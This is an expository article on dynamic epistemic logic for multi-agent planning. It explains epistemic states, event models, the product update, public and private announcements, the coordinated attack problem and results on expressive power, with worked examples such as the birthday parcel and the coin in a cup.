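# Dynamic epistemic logic for multi-agent planning: expressive power, nondeterminism and the cost of nested knowledge

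## Planning with knowledge: states, goals and nested belief

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) is a family of logics for describing how events change what a group of agents know, including what they know about one another's knowledge. An agent can be a person, a robot or a program. Epistemic planning uses such a logic for automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal. In most planning, the goal concerns only the outside world, such as getting a robot to its charging station or a crate to the right warehouse. An epistemic goal also concerns knowledge. In *DEL-based epistemic planning*, Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem as finding a route from the knowledge agents have now to the knowledge one would like them to have. The problem comes up wherever agents have to find something out, coordinate with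 each other or keep a secret.

### One agent: classical planning and belief states

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) builds the formalism from an everyday example. A parent has ordered a birthday present for their daughter. The present is at the post office and must be wrapped and at home by tomorrow.

Classical planning describes such an errand with a finite set of atoms, which are basic facts that are either true or false, such as "the parent is at home" or "the parent has the parcel". A state is the set of atoms that are true at a given moment. An action has a precondition, which must hold for the agent to carry it out, and a postcondition, which lists the atoms it makes true or false. Wrapping the parcel, for instance, requires having it. A classical planning task consists of an initial state, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. A plan is a finite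 sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in order from the initial state to reach a state where the goal formula is true. Four actions are enough for the errand: go to the post office, pick up the parcel, go home and wrap it. Classical planning assumes that the agent sees everything and that every action has exactly one outcome.

With n atoms there are 2ⁿ states, since each atom is either true or false. Actions cannot add new atoms, so the state space is finite. If we draw each state as a point and each action as an arrow, a plan is a path through a finite graph, and an algorithm can always determine whether one exists by exploring until it reaches a goal state or runs out of new states. But the graph can be enormous. In Bolander's example, a parent has to bring home n parcels one at a time. The length of the shortest plan grows only in proportion to n, but there are at least 2ⁿ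 states, which is more than a billion for thirty parcels. Planning researchers therefore measure the difficulty of a task against the length of its compact description (atoms, actions and goal) rather than the size of the graph.

Now suppose the town has two post offices and the parent does not know which one has the parcel. A single set of true atoms can no longer represent the parent's situation. The usual remedy is a belief state, which is the set of all fact assignments that the agent considers possible. At the start it has two members, one for each possible location of the parcel. The agent knows a formula if it is true in every member, so the parent knows that the parcel is at one of the two offices, but not which one. The parent can still plan to try the first office, try the second, go home and wrap the parcel. This plan has six actions, counting the walks, and it works whichever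 office has the parcel.

Planning under partial observability searches through belief states, which are sets of fact assignments, instead of through single states. Three atoms give 8 fact assignments and 256 sets of them, and n atoms give 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets. This number is still finite, so exhaustive search terminates.

### Several agents: epistemic states

In Bolander and colleagues' version of the errand, the goal has three parts: the parent should have the parcel, the husband should know this (or he will make the trip for nothing), and the daughter should not know it. The second and third parts are conditions on other people's knowledge, which a belief state cannot represent.

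Epistemic logic represents beliefs about other agents' beliefs without nesting sets of states inside one another. If the husband and the daughter had belief states of their own, the parent might be unsure which one the daughter is in, the husband might be unsure what the parent thinks about that, and each level of uncertainty would add another layer of sets. An epistemic state consists of a finite set of possible worlds, a list of the atoms true in each world, a relation for each agent that links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there, and one or more designated worlds, which stand for the actual situation.

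Two worlds are enough for the birthday parcel. Let p be the atom "the parent has the parcel".

| World | Is p true? | Parent and husband consider possible | Daughter considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (designated) | yes | w1 | w1 and w2 |
| w2 | no | w2 | w1 and w2 |

The language for describing such states has atoms, "not", "and", and a knowledge operator K for each agent. K_d p means "the daughter knows p", and K_h p means "the husband knows p". An atom is true at a world if it is on that world's list, and "not" and "and" work as usual. K_d φ is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that the daughter considers possible from w.

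The goal can now be written as the formula p ∧ K_h p ∧ ¬K_d p. All three conjuncts are true at w1. The parent has the parcel, so p is true. The husband considers only w1 possible, so K_h p is true. The daughter also considers w2 possible, where p is false, so ¬K_d p is true.

Knowledge operators can be nested. At w1 the daughter knows that her father knows whether p is true, because in w1 he knows that it is and in w2 he knows that it isn't. The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside each other. An atom has depth 0, adding "not" leaves the depth unchanged, a formula joined by "and" has the larger depth of its two sides, and each K adds one to the depth of the formula it applies to. The parcel goal contains two knowledge operators but has depth 1, because neither is inside the other. "The husband knows that the daughter does not know p" has depth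 2.

An epistemic state with a single designated world describes the situation as an all-seeing observer would, and a planner rarely has that view. In *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, Bolander and Andersen (2011) therefore also designate every world that could be actual as far as the planning agent can tell, and count a formula as true in the state when it is true in every designated world. An ordinary belief state is the special case in which there is one agent, every world is designated, and the agent cannot tell any two worlds apart. The new notation also lets us separate what the agent cannot tell while planning from what it will be unable to tell when acting, a distinction that a belief state blurs. While planning, the parent cannot tell whether the visit to the first post office will succeed, so both outcomes are designated. At the counter the parent will see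 which outcome has occurred, so no link for the parent joins the two worlds.

### Knowledge and false belief

In the table, every agent's relation is an equivalence relation, meaning that each world is linked to itself, links run in both directions, and any two worlds connected by two links in a row are also linked directly. The resulting logic, S5, is the usual logic of knowledge. In S5, whatever an agent knows is true, because the agent always considers the actual world possible. Agents also know what they know and what they do not know.

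The daughter in the table is ignorant but suspicious, since she considers it possible that the parcel is already in the house. We can model a well-kept surprise by changing her relation so that from either world she considers only w2 possible. At w1 she then falsely believes that the parent does not have the parcel. Bolander and colleagues show that S5 rules this out, because an agent with a false belief cannot consider the actual world possible, and under an equivalence relation an agent always does. KD45, the usual logic of belief, requires only that an agent's beliefs are consistent (from every world the agent considers at least one world possible) and that agents are right about what they themselves believe and do not believe, not that their beliefs are true. The daughter's new relation satisfies both conditions.

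Both daughters satisfy the third part of the goal, because neither knows p. A parent who wants the daughter to suspect nothing needs a stronger goal, that she believes p is false. The choice between S5 and KD45 thus determines which goals are worth stating. Papers differ in the conditions they place on accessibility relations. Bolander and Andersen use equivalence relations for simplicity and remark that most of their work would also hold under weaker conditions. Bolander and colleagues (2020) impose no conditions unless they say so, and write K for both knowledge and belief.

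### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). In an epistemic state, φ is common knowledge at a world if φ is true at every world reachable from it by following any number of links, whichever agents they belong to. In the table, p is not common knowledge at w1, because the daughter's link leads to w2, where p is false. "The husband knows whether p" is common knowledge at w1, because it is true at both worlds.

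A third world is needed to show the difference between common knowledge and everyone merely knowing. In this example, which leaves out the daughter, the parent has fetched the parcel and left the husband a note, but has not seen whether he read it. In u1 he has read it. In u2 the parcel is there but the note is unread. In u3 there is no parcel and no note. The parent cannot tell u1 from u2, and the husband cannot tell u2 from u3, because he has read nothing in either. If u1 is the actual world, both of them know p, but the parent does not know that the husband knows it. So p is not common knowledge, because the parent's link from u1 to u2 and the husband's link from u2 to u3 lead to a world where p is false.

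### When two epistemic states are the same

Epistemic states can contain idle detail. Take two worlds in which p is true and which nobody can tell apart, one where the morning clerk handed over the parcel and one where the afternoon clerk did. If no atom mentions the clerk, a single world with p true would serve as well. Bisimulation makes this exact. In the definition that Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, use, a bisimulation pairs worlds of one state with worlds of another under these conditions:

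- It pairs the two designated worlds with each other.
- Paired worlds have the same true atoms.
- If an agent considers some world possible from one member of a pair, the agent also considers a partner of that world possible from the other member, and this holds in both directions.

Pairing both clerk worlds with the single world meets every condition. By a standard theorem of modal logic, two finite epistemic states satisfy the same formulas if and only if there is a bisimulation between them. A planner can therefore replace a state with its contraction, the smallest state that satisfies the same formulas.

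No contraction can merge w1 with w2 in the table, because they disagree about p. In the note example, u1 and u2 have the same true atoms but still cannot merge, because the husband knows p in one and not in the other. With a single S5 agent, two worlds with the same facts that the agent cannot tell apart are always bisimilar, so a finite set of atoms allows only finitely many states that are distinguishable in the language. With two agents, worlds can agree on every fact and differ in what one agent knows about the other's knowledge, or about the other's knowledge of the first agent's knowledge, and so on without limit. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel (2011), in *DEL planning and some tractable cases*, contrast this with STRIPS, the best-known language for classical planning. In STRIPS the number of states may explode, but the size of each state is fixed once the atoms are, whereas DEL states can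 grow.

### The plan existence problem

Like a classical planning task, an epistemic planning task consists of an initial state, a finite set of actions and a goal formula. The initial state is an epistemic state, and the goal formula may contain knowledge operators. The actions are event models, which describe what events might be happening and which agents can tell them apart. The plan existence problem is to decide, for any such task, whether some finite sequence of actions leads from the initial state to a state where the goal formula is true. Each action must be applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce.

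In a number puzzle that Bolander and colleagues (2020) formalise, whether a plan exists can depend on the range of possible numbers. Anne receives an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and N, and both know that the numbers are consecutive. Their only actions are truthful announcements that they know, or do not know, the other's number. The goal is for both to know. Let N be 6, with Anne holding 2 and Bill 1. Anne announces that she does not know Bill's number. This excludes her holding 0 or 6, since with either she would know his number, so Bill concludes that she has 2. He announces that he knows, and then Anne knows too. Now let N be 2, with Anne and Bill holding the same numbers as before. Anne knows Bill's number from the start and Bill does not know hers. Announcing either fact excludes no possibilities, so the state never changes and no plan exists.

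How hard the problem is depends on which tasks one admits, and a few terms from complexity theory are needed to say so.

- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the correct yes or no, after finitely many steps, on every input.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
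- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time; 2-EXPTIME allows a doubly exponential time, and so on upwards.

Each of these classes contains the ones listed before it, and a problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in it. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete. Bolander and Andersen proved that epistemic planning is decidable for a single agent but only semi-decidable for several. With several agents, a search through ever longer sequences of actions will find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

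### Origins

The logic of knowledge is much older than the idea of planning with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) traces its formal study to work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka interpreted "knows" in terms of possible worlds. Logicians turned to groups of knowers in the 1980s and 1990s. Work on logics of changing knowledge began in the late 1980s, and in 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced event models, which can describe public announcements and private suspicions in a single framework.

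Several people then thought of planning with event models at about the same time. Löwe, Pacuit and Witzel defined a "DEL planning problem" in a 2010 preprint, *Planning based on dynamic epistemic logic*. Bolander and Andersen published their paper in 2011 and called the approach epistemic planning. Löwe and colleagues write that the results were discovered independently, but note that Bolander and Andersen cite the preprint. Bolander and colleagues (2024) write that Guillaume Aucher also had the idea independently, as did Pere Pardo and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh. Their papers appeared in 2012.

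In 2011, Bolander and Andersen allowed actions that change facts as well as knowledge, and asked whether an algorithm can decide if a plan exists. Löwe and colleagues, also writing in 2011, left out fact-changing actions and instead looked for kinds of action that keep planning fast. Their test case was a computer game in which a thief exploits the guards' mistaken beliefs about where the thief is.

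## How an action changes what each agent knows

Suppose Anne shakes a coin in a cup and turns the cup over onto the table, so that neither she nor Bill knows which side is up. Anne then lifts the cup and looks. If Bill is watching from across the table, he learns that she now knows which side is up, though he still doesn't know himself. If his back is turned, he still believes that she doesn't know either. The coin doesn't move in either case, and Anne learns the same thing both times. To distinguish the two actions, a planner needs a description of how each action looks to each agent, as well as its preconditions and effects. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi (2008), in *Semantic results for ontic and epistemic change*, use this example to show how event models provide that information.

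### Event models

An event model has the same shape as an epistemic state, with events in place of worlds. It consists of:

- a finite, non-empty set of events, which are the things that might be happening when someone carries out the action;
- a relation Q_i for each agent i, where e Q_i f means that while e is happening, agent i considers it possible that f is happening;
- a precondition pre(e) for each event e, which is a formula that must hold in a world for e to happen there;
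- a postcondition post(e, p) for each event e and atom p, which is a formula whose truth value before the event becomes the truth value of p after it.

An epistemic action is an event model together with its designated events, the ones that may actually occur. An action has one designated event if its outcome is fixed and several if it is not.

Let p be "the coin shows heads", and suppose that p is true and Anne looks at the coin without Bill noticing. Two events are enough to model this action. The event *look* has precondition p. The event *skip*, in which only time passes, has precondition ⊤, a formula that is always true. Neither event changes any facts. While *look* is happening, Anne considers only *look* possible and Bill considers only *skip* possible. While *skip* is happening, both consider only *skip* possible. The designated event is *look*.

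Postconditions can do more than the effects of a classical action. Setting p to ⊤ makes p true, and setting it to ⊥, a formula that is always false, makes it false. The assignment p := ¬p turns the coin over, whichever side was up. All assignments use the values from before the event, so p := q together with q := p swaps the values of p and q. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that ⊤ and ⊥ are enough. For example, one can split the event of turning the coin over into an event for heads, which makes p false, and an event for tails, which makes p true. With this method, turning k coins over at once takes 2ᵏ events instead of one.

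### The product update

The product update combines an epistemic state s with an epistemic action α to give the next state, s ⊗ α. Burigana and Fabiano (2026), in *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language*, define it in the official guideline for the epistemic planning track of the 2026 International Planning Competition. Writing R_i for agent i's relation on the worlds of s, we get the new state as follows:

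- **Worlds.** The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) for which pre(e) is true at w.
- **Links.** From (w, e), agent i considers (v, f) possible exactly when w R_i v and e Q_i f.
- **Facts.** An atom p is true at (w, e) exactly when post(e, p) is true at w.
- **Designated worlds.** The pair (w, e) is designated exactly when both w and e are.

To apply an action, we pair every world with every event and keep the pairs where the world satisfies the event's precondition. We link two pairs for an agent when that agent's relations link both their worlds and their events. Then we apply the postconditions. The action is applicable only if each designated world satisfies the precondition of at least one designated event.

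The initial state has two worlds, H for heads and T for tails. H is designated, and neither Anne nor Bill can tell H from T. Pairing these worlds with *look* and *skip* gives four combinations, but (T, *look*) is removed because *look* requires p, which is false at T. Three worlds remain. At the actual world, (H, *look*), Anne considers only (H, *look*) possible, so she knows that the coin shows heads. Bill considers (H, *skip*) and (T, *skip*) possible. These two worlds are a copy of the old state, so Bill still doesn't know which side the coin shows, and he now wrongly believes that Anne doesn't know either.

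*Look* has no postconditions, so it is a purely epistemic action. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) explains the idea behind the rule for links, which is that an agent can tell two worlds apart after an action only if it could do so before, or if it can tell what happened in one from what happened in the other. Under this rule, a purely epistemic action never makes an agent forget a fact, because every world the agent considers possible afterwards comes from one it considered possible before, and the facts in it are unchanged.

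### Announcements

Announcements differ mainly in what they reveal to outsiders, the agents who do not hear the message. Burigana and Fabiano define three standard cases.

| Announcement of φ | Events | Agents who hear it | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | one, with precondition φ | consider only that event possible | there are none |
| Semi-private | one with precondition φ, one with ¬φ | can tell the events apart | cannot tell the events apart |
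| Private | one with precondition φ, and *skip* | consider only the event that occurs possible | consider only *skip* possible |

A public announcement of φ removes every world where φ is false and leaves the links among the other worlds unchanged. If φ is a plain fact, it becomes common knowledge. If φ is about knowledge, announcing it can make it false. *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions* (Baltag, Moss and Solecki, 1999) gives an example with three children, A, B and C. A and B have dirty faces and C has a clean one. Each child sees the other two faces but not their own, and all know that at least one child is dirty. That leaves seven possible worlds.

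A and B now announce to everyone that they don't know whether they are dirty. This rules out the world where only A is dirty, since A would then have seen two clean faces and concluded that he was dirty. It rules out the world where only B is dirty for the same reason. A sees a dirty B and a clean C, so before the announcement he couldn't tell whether he and B were both dirty or only B was. Now he knows that he is dirty, and B works out the same about herself, so their statement, which was true when they made it, is now false.

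In another version of the story, C falls asleep and A and B make their announcement only to each other. The new state has twelve worlds. Five survive the announcement and are the ones relevant to A and B. The other seven are the original worlds, and C considers two of those possible. She wakes up believing that A doesn't know whether he is dirty, which is no longer true. If A and B then announce publicly that they do know, their statement is false in every world C considers possible, so the product update leaves her with no possible worlds. She cannot conclude that the others talked while she slept, because her relation has no link to a world in which they did.

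To allow for suspicion, the modeller has to include it in the event model. Suppose C was only pretending to sleep and thought she heard whispering, while A and B believed she was asleep. Modelling this takes four events: an announcement that C suspects, a silence in which C suspects an announcement, an announcement made while C really sleeps, and *skip*. C cannot tell the suspected announcement from the silence. If A and B did whisper, they believe that C slept through it. For these three children and one whispered exchange, Baltag and colleagues' model of the resulting situation has 24 worlds.

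### Sensing and changes of fact

When Anne looks at the coin while Bill watches, the event model is the same as for a semi-private announcement. One event has precondition p and the other has ¬p. Anne can tell them apart because she sees the coin, but Bill cannot. The update removes Anne's link between heads and tails and keeps Bill's, so Bill knows that Anne knows which side is up. Sensing actions are commonly separable, meaning that their events have mutually inconsistent preconditions, so the world determines which one occurs.

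Asking a question is also a way of sensing. In the birthday errand, the parent might phone a post office employee to ask whether the parcel is there. Bolander represents the call by three events, one for each sincere answer. The precondition of "yes" is that the employee knows the parcel is there, of "no" that the employee knows it isn't, and of "I don't know" that the employee knows neither. The parent and the employee can tell the three events apart. Someone standing next to the parent hears the question but not the answer, so they can't tell which event occurred. An employee at the other post office is unaware of the call and considers only *skip* possible. Burigana and Fabiano call an action with these three groups of observers quasi-private.

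An ontic action, which changes facts, can be public or hidden in the same ways. If everyone watches Anne turn the coin to tails, a single event with the assignment p := ⊥ can model the action. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) has a minimal example of a hidden change. Two agents, a and b, both know p. An event then makes p false. Agent a notices the event, but b considers only *skip* possible. Afterwards a knows that p is false, and b still believes that p is true.

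One of van Ditmarsch and Kooi's actions is neither public nor fully hidden. Anne lifts the cup, looks, and by sleight of hand makes sure that the coin shows tails. Bill sees her look and considers it possible that she cheated. The event model has three events that Bill cannot tell apart: Anne sees heads and leaves the coin alone, Anne sees tails and leaves it alone, or Anne ensures tails. The product has four worlds, since Anne can ensure tails whichever way the coin lay. The three worlds with tails satisfy the same formulas, so the contraction has only two worlds. The same state would have resulted if the coin had landed tails and Anne had honestly looked. An epistemic state does not record past actions, so a modeller who needs a record that Anne cheated has to add an atom for it.

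Ontic actions can also destroy knowledge. Suppose that Anne has looked and knows that the coin shows heads. Bill then turns the coin over without looking, and Anne cannot tell whether he has done so. The two events are *flip*, with the assignment p := ¬p, and *skip*, and Anne's relation links them. The update turns the one world she considered possible into two, one with tails and one with heads, so she no longer knows which side is up.

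### Observability belongs to the action

Many planners for partial observability describe actions and observations separately. The action description specifies what happens, and a fixed partition of the worlds, or an observation function, determines which worlds the agent can tell apart when carrying out the plan. Bolander's example of the two post offices shows why this is not enough. Suppose the parcel is at the second office. The parent goes to the first, asks for the parcel without success and walks home. The facts are the same as at the start, with the parent at home and the parcel at the second office, but the parent now knows where the parcel is. A fixed partition of the worlds cannot represent this change because it depends only on the facts.

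With event models, the difference comes from the actions. Walking has a single event, so it leaves the parent's uncertainty unchanged. Trying to pick up the parcel has two events, success and failure, which the parent's relation does not link. The update therefore removes the parent's link between worlds where the parcel was at the first office and worlds where it is at the second, and walking home does not restore it. Aucher and Bolander, in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning*, count among the formalism's advantages that observability can vary from action to action and that the planner needs no observation function in addition to the action descriptions.

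Who sees an action can also depend on the situation. Wrapping the present at home gives the secret away if the daughter is at home, but not if she is out. In ordinary event models, these are two different actions. Bolander uses a variant in which links carry conditions. While the parent is wrapping the present, an agent considers *skip* possible only if that agent is somewhere else. A planner can then work out that the parent should wrap the present at the post office if the daughter is at home.

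Such conditions also make the models easier to write. Event models can be complex to specify directly because they contain every possible view of an action (*A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, 2026). Several languages therefore generate them from shorter descriptions. In *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015), the modeller sorts the agents into those who observe an action fully, partially or not at all, and a general recipe supplies the events and relations. In Burigana and Fabiano's language, the modeller writes the relations once for each type of observer and gives every agent a condition for belonging to each type. Exactly one of an agent's conditions must hold in any state, so the state determines how each agent sees the action.

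### The coordinated attack

Two generals, a and b, are camped on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Gray introduced this problem in 1978, and it became a standard example in the theory of distributed computing. Bolander and colleagues turn it into an epistemic planning task with two actions.

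Let d mean "general a will attack at dawn", let m_a mean that the messenger is with a, and let m_b mean that the messenger is with b. If m_a and m_b are both false, the enemy has the messenger. The initial state s0 has two worlds, w1 and w2. The messenger is with a in both, so m_a is true in both, but d is true only in w1, which is the actual world. General a can tell the worlds apart because the decision is his own, but general b cannot.

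The action send_ab has two events:

- *Delivery*, the designated event, has precondition d ∧ m_a. It makes m_a false and m_b true.
- *Loss* has precondition ⊤. It makes both m_a and m_b false.

General b can tell these events apart, but general a cannot, because he doesn't see whether the messenger arrives. The action send_ba is the same with the generals' roles swapped.

We can now compute s1 = s0 ⊗ send_ab. *Delivery* can happen in w1 but not in w2, where d is false, and *loss* can happen in both. This gives three worlds:

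- (w1, *delivery*), the actual world, where d and m_b are true;
- (w1, *loss*), where d is true and the messenger is gone;
- (w2, *loss*), where d is false and the messenger is gone.

General a's relation links (w1, *delivery*) with (w1, *loss*), since the world is the same and he can't distinguish the events. General b's relation links (w1, *loss*) with (w2, *loss*), since the event is the same and he couldn't distinguish the worlds. No other links join different worlds, so the state is a chain. In the actual world, b considers no other world possible, so he knows d. But a considers it possible that the messenger was lost, in which case b would not know d, so a doesn't know that b knows d.

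General b sends the messenger back with a confirmation. In s1, the precondition for this *delivery*, d ∧ m_b, holds only in the actual world, while *loss* can happen in all three worlds. The state s2 therefore has four worlds: a copy of the old chain without the messenger, and a new actual world. General b's relation links the new world to the copy because b doesn't know whether the messenger arrived. When a confirms the confirmation, the update adds another world in the same way, so s3 has five.

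| State | Worlds | Links from the actual world to the world where d is false | Newly true | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 2 | b | | K_b d |
| s1 | 3 | a, b | K_b d | K_a K_b d |
| s2 | 4 | b, a, b | K_a K_b d | K_b K_a K_b d |
| s3 | 5 | a, b, a, b | K_b K_a K_b d | K_a K_b K_a K_b d |

Each message makes the formula in the last column of the previous row true, but the formula in the new row, which has one more knowledge operator, is still false. The list of links shows why. K_a K_b d is false whenever a link for a followed by a link for b leads to a world where d is false, and every delivery adds one link to the path to such a world. Because a path always remains, d never becomes common knowledge, which requires that no path of any length lead to a world where d is false.

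The difficulty of the planning task depends on the goal. Let E d mean "both generals know d", E² d mean "both know that both know d", and so on. *Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2020) notes that a plan of length n achieves Eⁿ d, but no plan makes d common knowledge. The second claim holds because the messenger is always with one of the generals in the actual world, so exactly one of the two actions is applicable in each state. The reachable states therefore form a single infinite sequence, s0, s1, s2, ..., and each contains a reachable world where d is false. The designated event is always *delivery*, so the generals fail even though every message gets through.

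Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, show that no number of delivered messages is enough for the generals to attack safely, whatever the messages contain. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It can't be zero, because b would then know nothing of the plan. So there is a last message, and its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the intended receiver must attack too, whether or not the message arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary and a smaller number would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest. Halpern and Moses also proved that when the generals attack in a coordinated way, the attack must be common knowledge between them, which no finite number of confirmations can establish.

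The whole difficulty comes from one link in the event model, which represents general a's inability to tell *delivery* from *loss*. If the enemy could not capture the messenger, we could delete this link. After a single message, both generals would then consider only the actual world possible, and d would be common knowledge. A public announcement of d has the same effect, since it removes w2.

Bolander and colleagues' version needs only two actions because the messenger's position takes the place of the message's content. Without postconditions, each round would need a new announcement ("I know that you know that I know…"), but a planning task may contain only finitely many actions. With postconditions, the states still grow without limit, and contraction does not prevent this because each state satisfies formulas that the previous one does not.

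### Two private announcements

The generals want to share as much knowledge as they can, whereas in an example by Aucher and Bolander, two agents, 0 and 1, should both learn a fact p without either knowing that the other has learned it. The goal formula is K_0 p ∧ K_1 p ∧ ¬K_0 K_1 p ∧ ¬K_1 K_0 p. At the start p is true and neither agent knows whether it is. The plan is to announce p privately to 0 and then privately to 1.

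After the announcement to agent 0 there are three worlds, as there were after Anne's unnoticed look at the coin. Agent 0 knows p, and agent 1 believes nothing has happened. The announcement to agent 1 again pairs each world with two events, which gives six pairs. The announcement's precondition p excludes one of them, so five worlds remain.

| World | Who has heard the news? | Is p true? | 0 considers possible | 1 considers possible |
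|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 (designated) | both | yes | x2 | x3 |
| x2 | only 0 | yes | x2 | x4 and x5 |
| x3 | only 1 | yes | x4 and x5 | x3 |
| x4 | neither | yes | x4 and x5 | x4 and x5 |
| x5 | neither | no | x4 and x5 | x4 and x5 |

In x1, agent 0 considers only x2 possible, and p is true there, so 0 knows p. But in x2 agent 1 considers x5 possible, where p is false, so 0 wrongly believes that 1 doesn't know p. Agent 1 makes the same mistake about 0. The plan achieves slightly more than the goal requires, because each agent positively believes that the other doesn't know p. Neither agent considers the actual world possible, so no S5 state could represent this outcome.

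The secrecy depends on what the outsider notices. Suppose each agent hears the same news as before but also sees the other receive news, without hearing what the other is told, so that both announcements are semi-private. The announcement to 0 then removes 0's link between the world where p is true and the world where it is false, and the announcement to 1 removes 1's link. No link now connects the two worlds, so p is common knowledge.

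## What the formalism can express and what it leaves out

Writers on epistemic planning often call DEL expressive. This can mean that it can model many situations, that its language can state many things about them, or that its descriptions are short, and DEL does not do equally well on all three.

Van Ditmarsch and Kooi proved that for any two finite epistemic states, some epistemic action turns the first into the second. They build the action from the target state. Each world of the target becomes an event that can happen in any world and that sets every atom to its value in the target world, and the links between worlds become links between events. The product update then gives a state that satisfies the same formulas as the target, provided that every agent considered at least one world possible throughout the old state. DEL's limits therefore come from what the natural description of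 an action does to a state, how successive states fit together, and how long the descriptions are.

### What event operators add to the language

A formula built from atoms, "not", "and" and K describes a single state. We can extend this basic language with an operator for each action. Let [ψ]φ mean "if ψ is true, then φ holds after a public announcement of ψ". This looks like a real gain, since we can now write formulas about what would happen. But van Ditmarsch (2020), in *To Be Announced*, a survey of such logics, sets out reduction axioms, which are equivalences that let us rewrite every formula with announcement operators as one without them. The two most important are:

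- [ψ]p ↔ (ψ → p), for an atom p
- [ψ]K_a φ ↔ (ψ → K_a [ψ]φ)

The first axiom holds because announcements do not change facts. Under the second, agent a knows φ after a true announcement of ψ exactly when a knew beforehand that φ would hold after the announcement. Similar axioms cover "not" and "and". Applied repeatedly, these axioms move the announcement operator further into the formula until it reaches an atom and disappears.

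For example, [p]K_a p means "after an announcement of p, agent a knows p". It is equivalent to p → K_a [p]p by the second axiom, and [p]p is equivalent to p → p by the first. Since p → p is always true and agents know whatever is always true, the whole formula is always true.

The axiom for event models has the same form. The formula [e]φ means "if event e can happen, then φ holds after it". Then [e]K_a φ is equivalent to pre(e) → (K_a [f]φ for every event f that a considers possible while e is happening). If events can change facts, [e]p becomes pre(e) → post(e, p), which is the product update's rule for facts. In the example of Anne's unnoticed look at the coin, let p be "the coin shows heads". Bill considers only *skip* possible, so [*look*]K_B p reduces to p → K_B p. If the coin shows heads, Bill knows this after the look exactly when he knew it before.

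Two states that satisfy the same basic formulas also satisfy the same formulas with event operators. Similarly, *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) notes that bisimilar states remain bisimilar after any epistemic action, so contracting a state never affects the rest of a plan.

The operators do allow shorter formulas. Suppose an action has two events that no agent can tell apart. Moving the operator past each K then doubles the number of copies of what follows, so eliminating the operator from a formula with ten nested K's produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the innermost part.

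Common knowledge is an exception. After an announcement of ψ, common knowledge depends only on paths through worlds where ψ was true. The ordinary common-knowledge operator covers all paths, and in general no formula built with it can replace the announcement. But bisimilar states satisfy the same common-knowledge formulas, so even here the announcement operators do not distinguish any two finite states that the basic language does not already distinguish.

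### Plans of any length

The condition that a plan of fixed length works is again a basic formula. We can also merge the whole plan into one action. Van Ditmarsch describes how to compose two purely epistemic actions. The events of the new action are pairs (e, e′), and the precondition of a pair is pre(e) ∧ [e]pre(e′), meaning that e can happen and e′ can happen after it. Composing ten actions with two events each gives a single action with 1,024 events.

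The plan existence problem is to decide whether any of the infinitely many action sequences, of any finite length, reaches the goal. Aucher and Bolander express this with an iteration operator. The formula [A*]φ means that φ holds after every finite sequence of actions from the set A, so a plan for the goal φ exists exactly when ¬[A*]¬φ is true in the initial state. They prove that no algorithm can evaluate all formulas with this operator, even in a given finite state. Evaluating a basic formula in a finite state is routine, so no algorithm can translate every formula with the operator into a basic one.

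Van Ditmarsch's survey also covers an operator meaning "there is a public announcement after which φ". Suppose p is true, Bill knows whether p is true, Anne does not, and all this is common knowledge. If p is the only fact, no announcement can leave Anne knowing p without Bill knowing that she does, because whenever Anne learns p from an announcement, Bill knows that she has. Such an announcement becomes possible if there is also an unrelated fact q, which is false, and Anne knows whether q is true but Bill doesn't. Someone announces "p or q". Anne knows that q is false, so she concludes that p is true. Bill considers it possible that q is true, in which case Anne would have learned nothing about p, so he doesn't know that she knows p.

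Every formula that does not mention q has the same truth value in both initial situations. A basic formula mentions only finitely many atoms, so some atom it does not mention can always take the place of q. Therefore no basic formula is equivalent to "some announcement achieves this". This operator differs from a planning task, which has finitely many actions but no limit on the number of steps. The operator ranges over infinitely many announcements but needs only one step, because any two successive announcements can be replaced by a single one.

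### Histories that product updates cannot generate

Temporal epistemic logics describe change with models that contain all possible histories, which are sequences of events, and a relation for each agent that links the histories the agent cannot tell apart. Aucher and Bolander point out that these formalisms require the modeller to specify the whole state space explicitly, while in DEL it follows from the initial state and the actions.

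This raises the question of which temporal models DEL can generate. Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Eric Pacuit answered it for purely epistemic actions in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (2009). They assume that facts do not change and that bisimilar situations allow the same events. Write he for the history h followed by the event e. A temporal model then comes from a sequence of product updates exactly when it has three properties:

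- **Synchronicity.** If an agent cannot tell two histories apart, they have the same length.
- **Perfect recall.** If an agent cannot tell he from h′e′, the agent could not tell h from h′ either.
- **No miracles.** Suppose an agent cannot tell h from h′, and at the same stage there are two histories, one ending in e and one in e′, that the agent cannot tell apart. Then the agent cannot tell he from h′e′.

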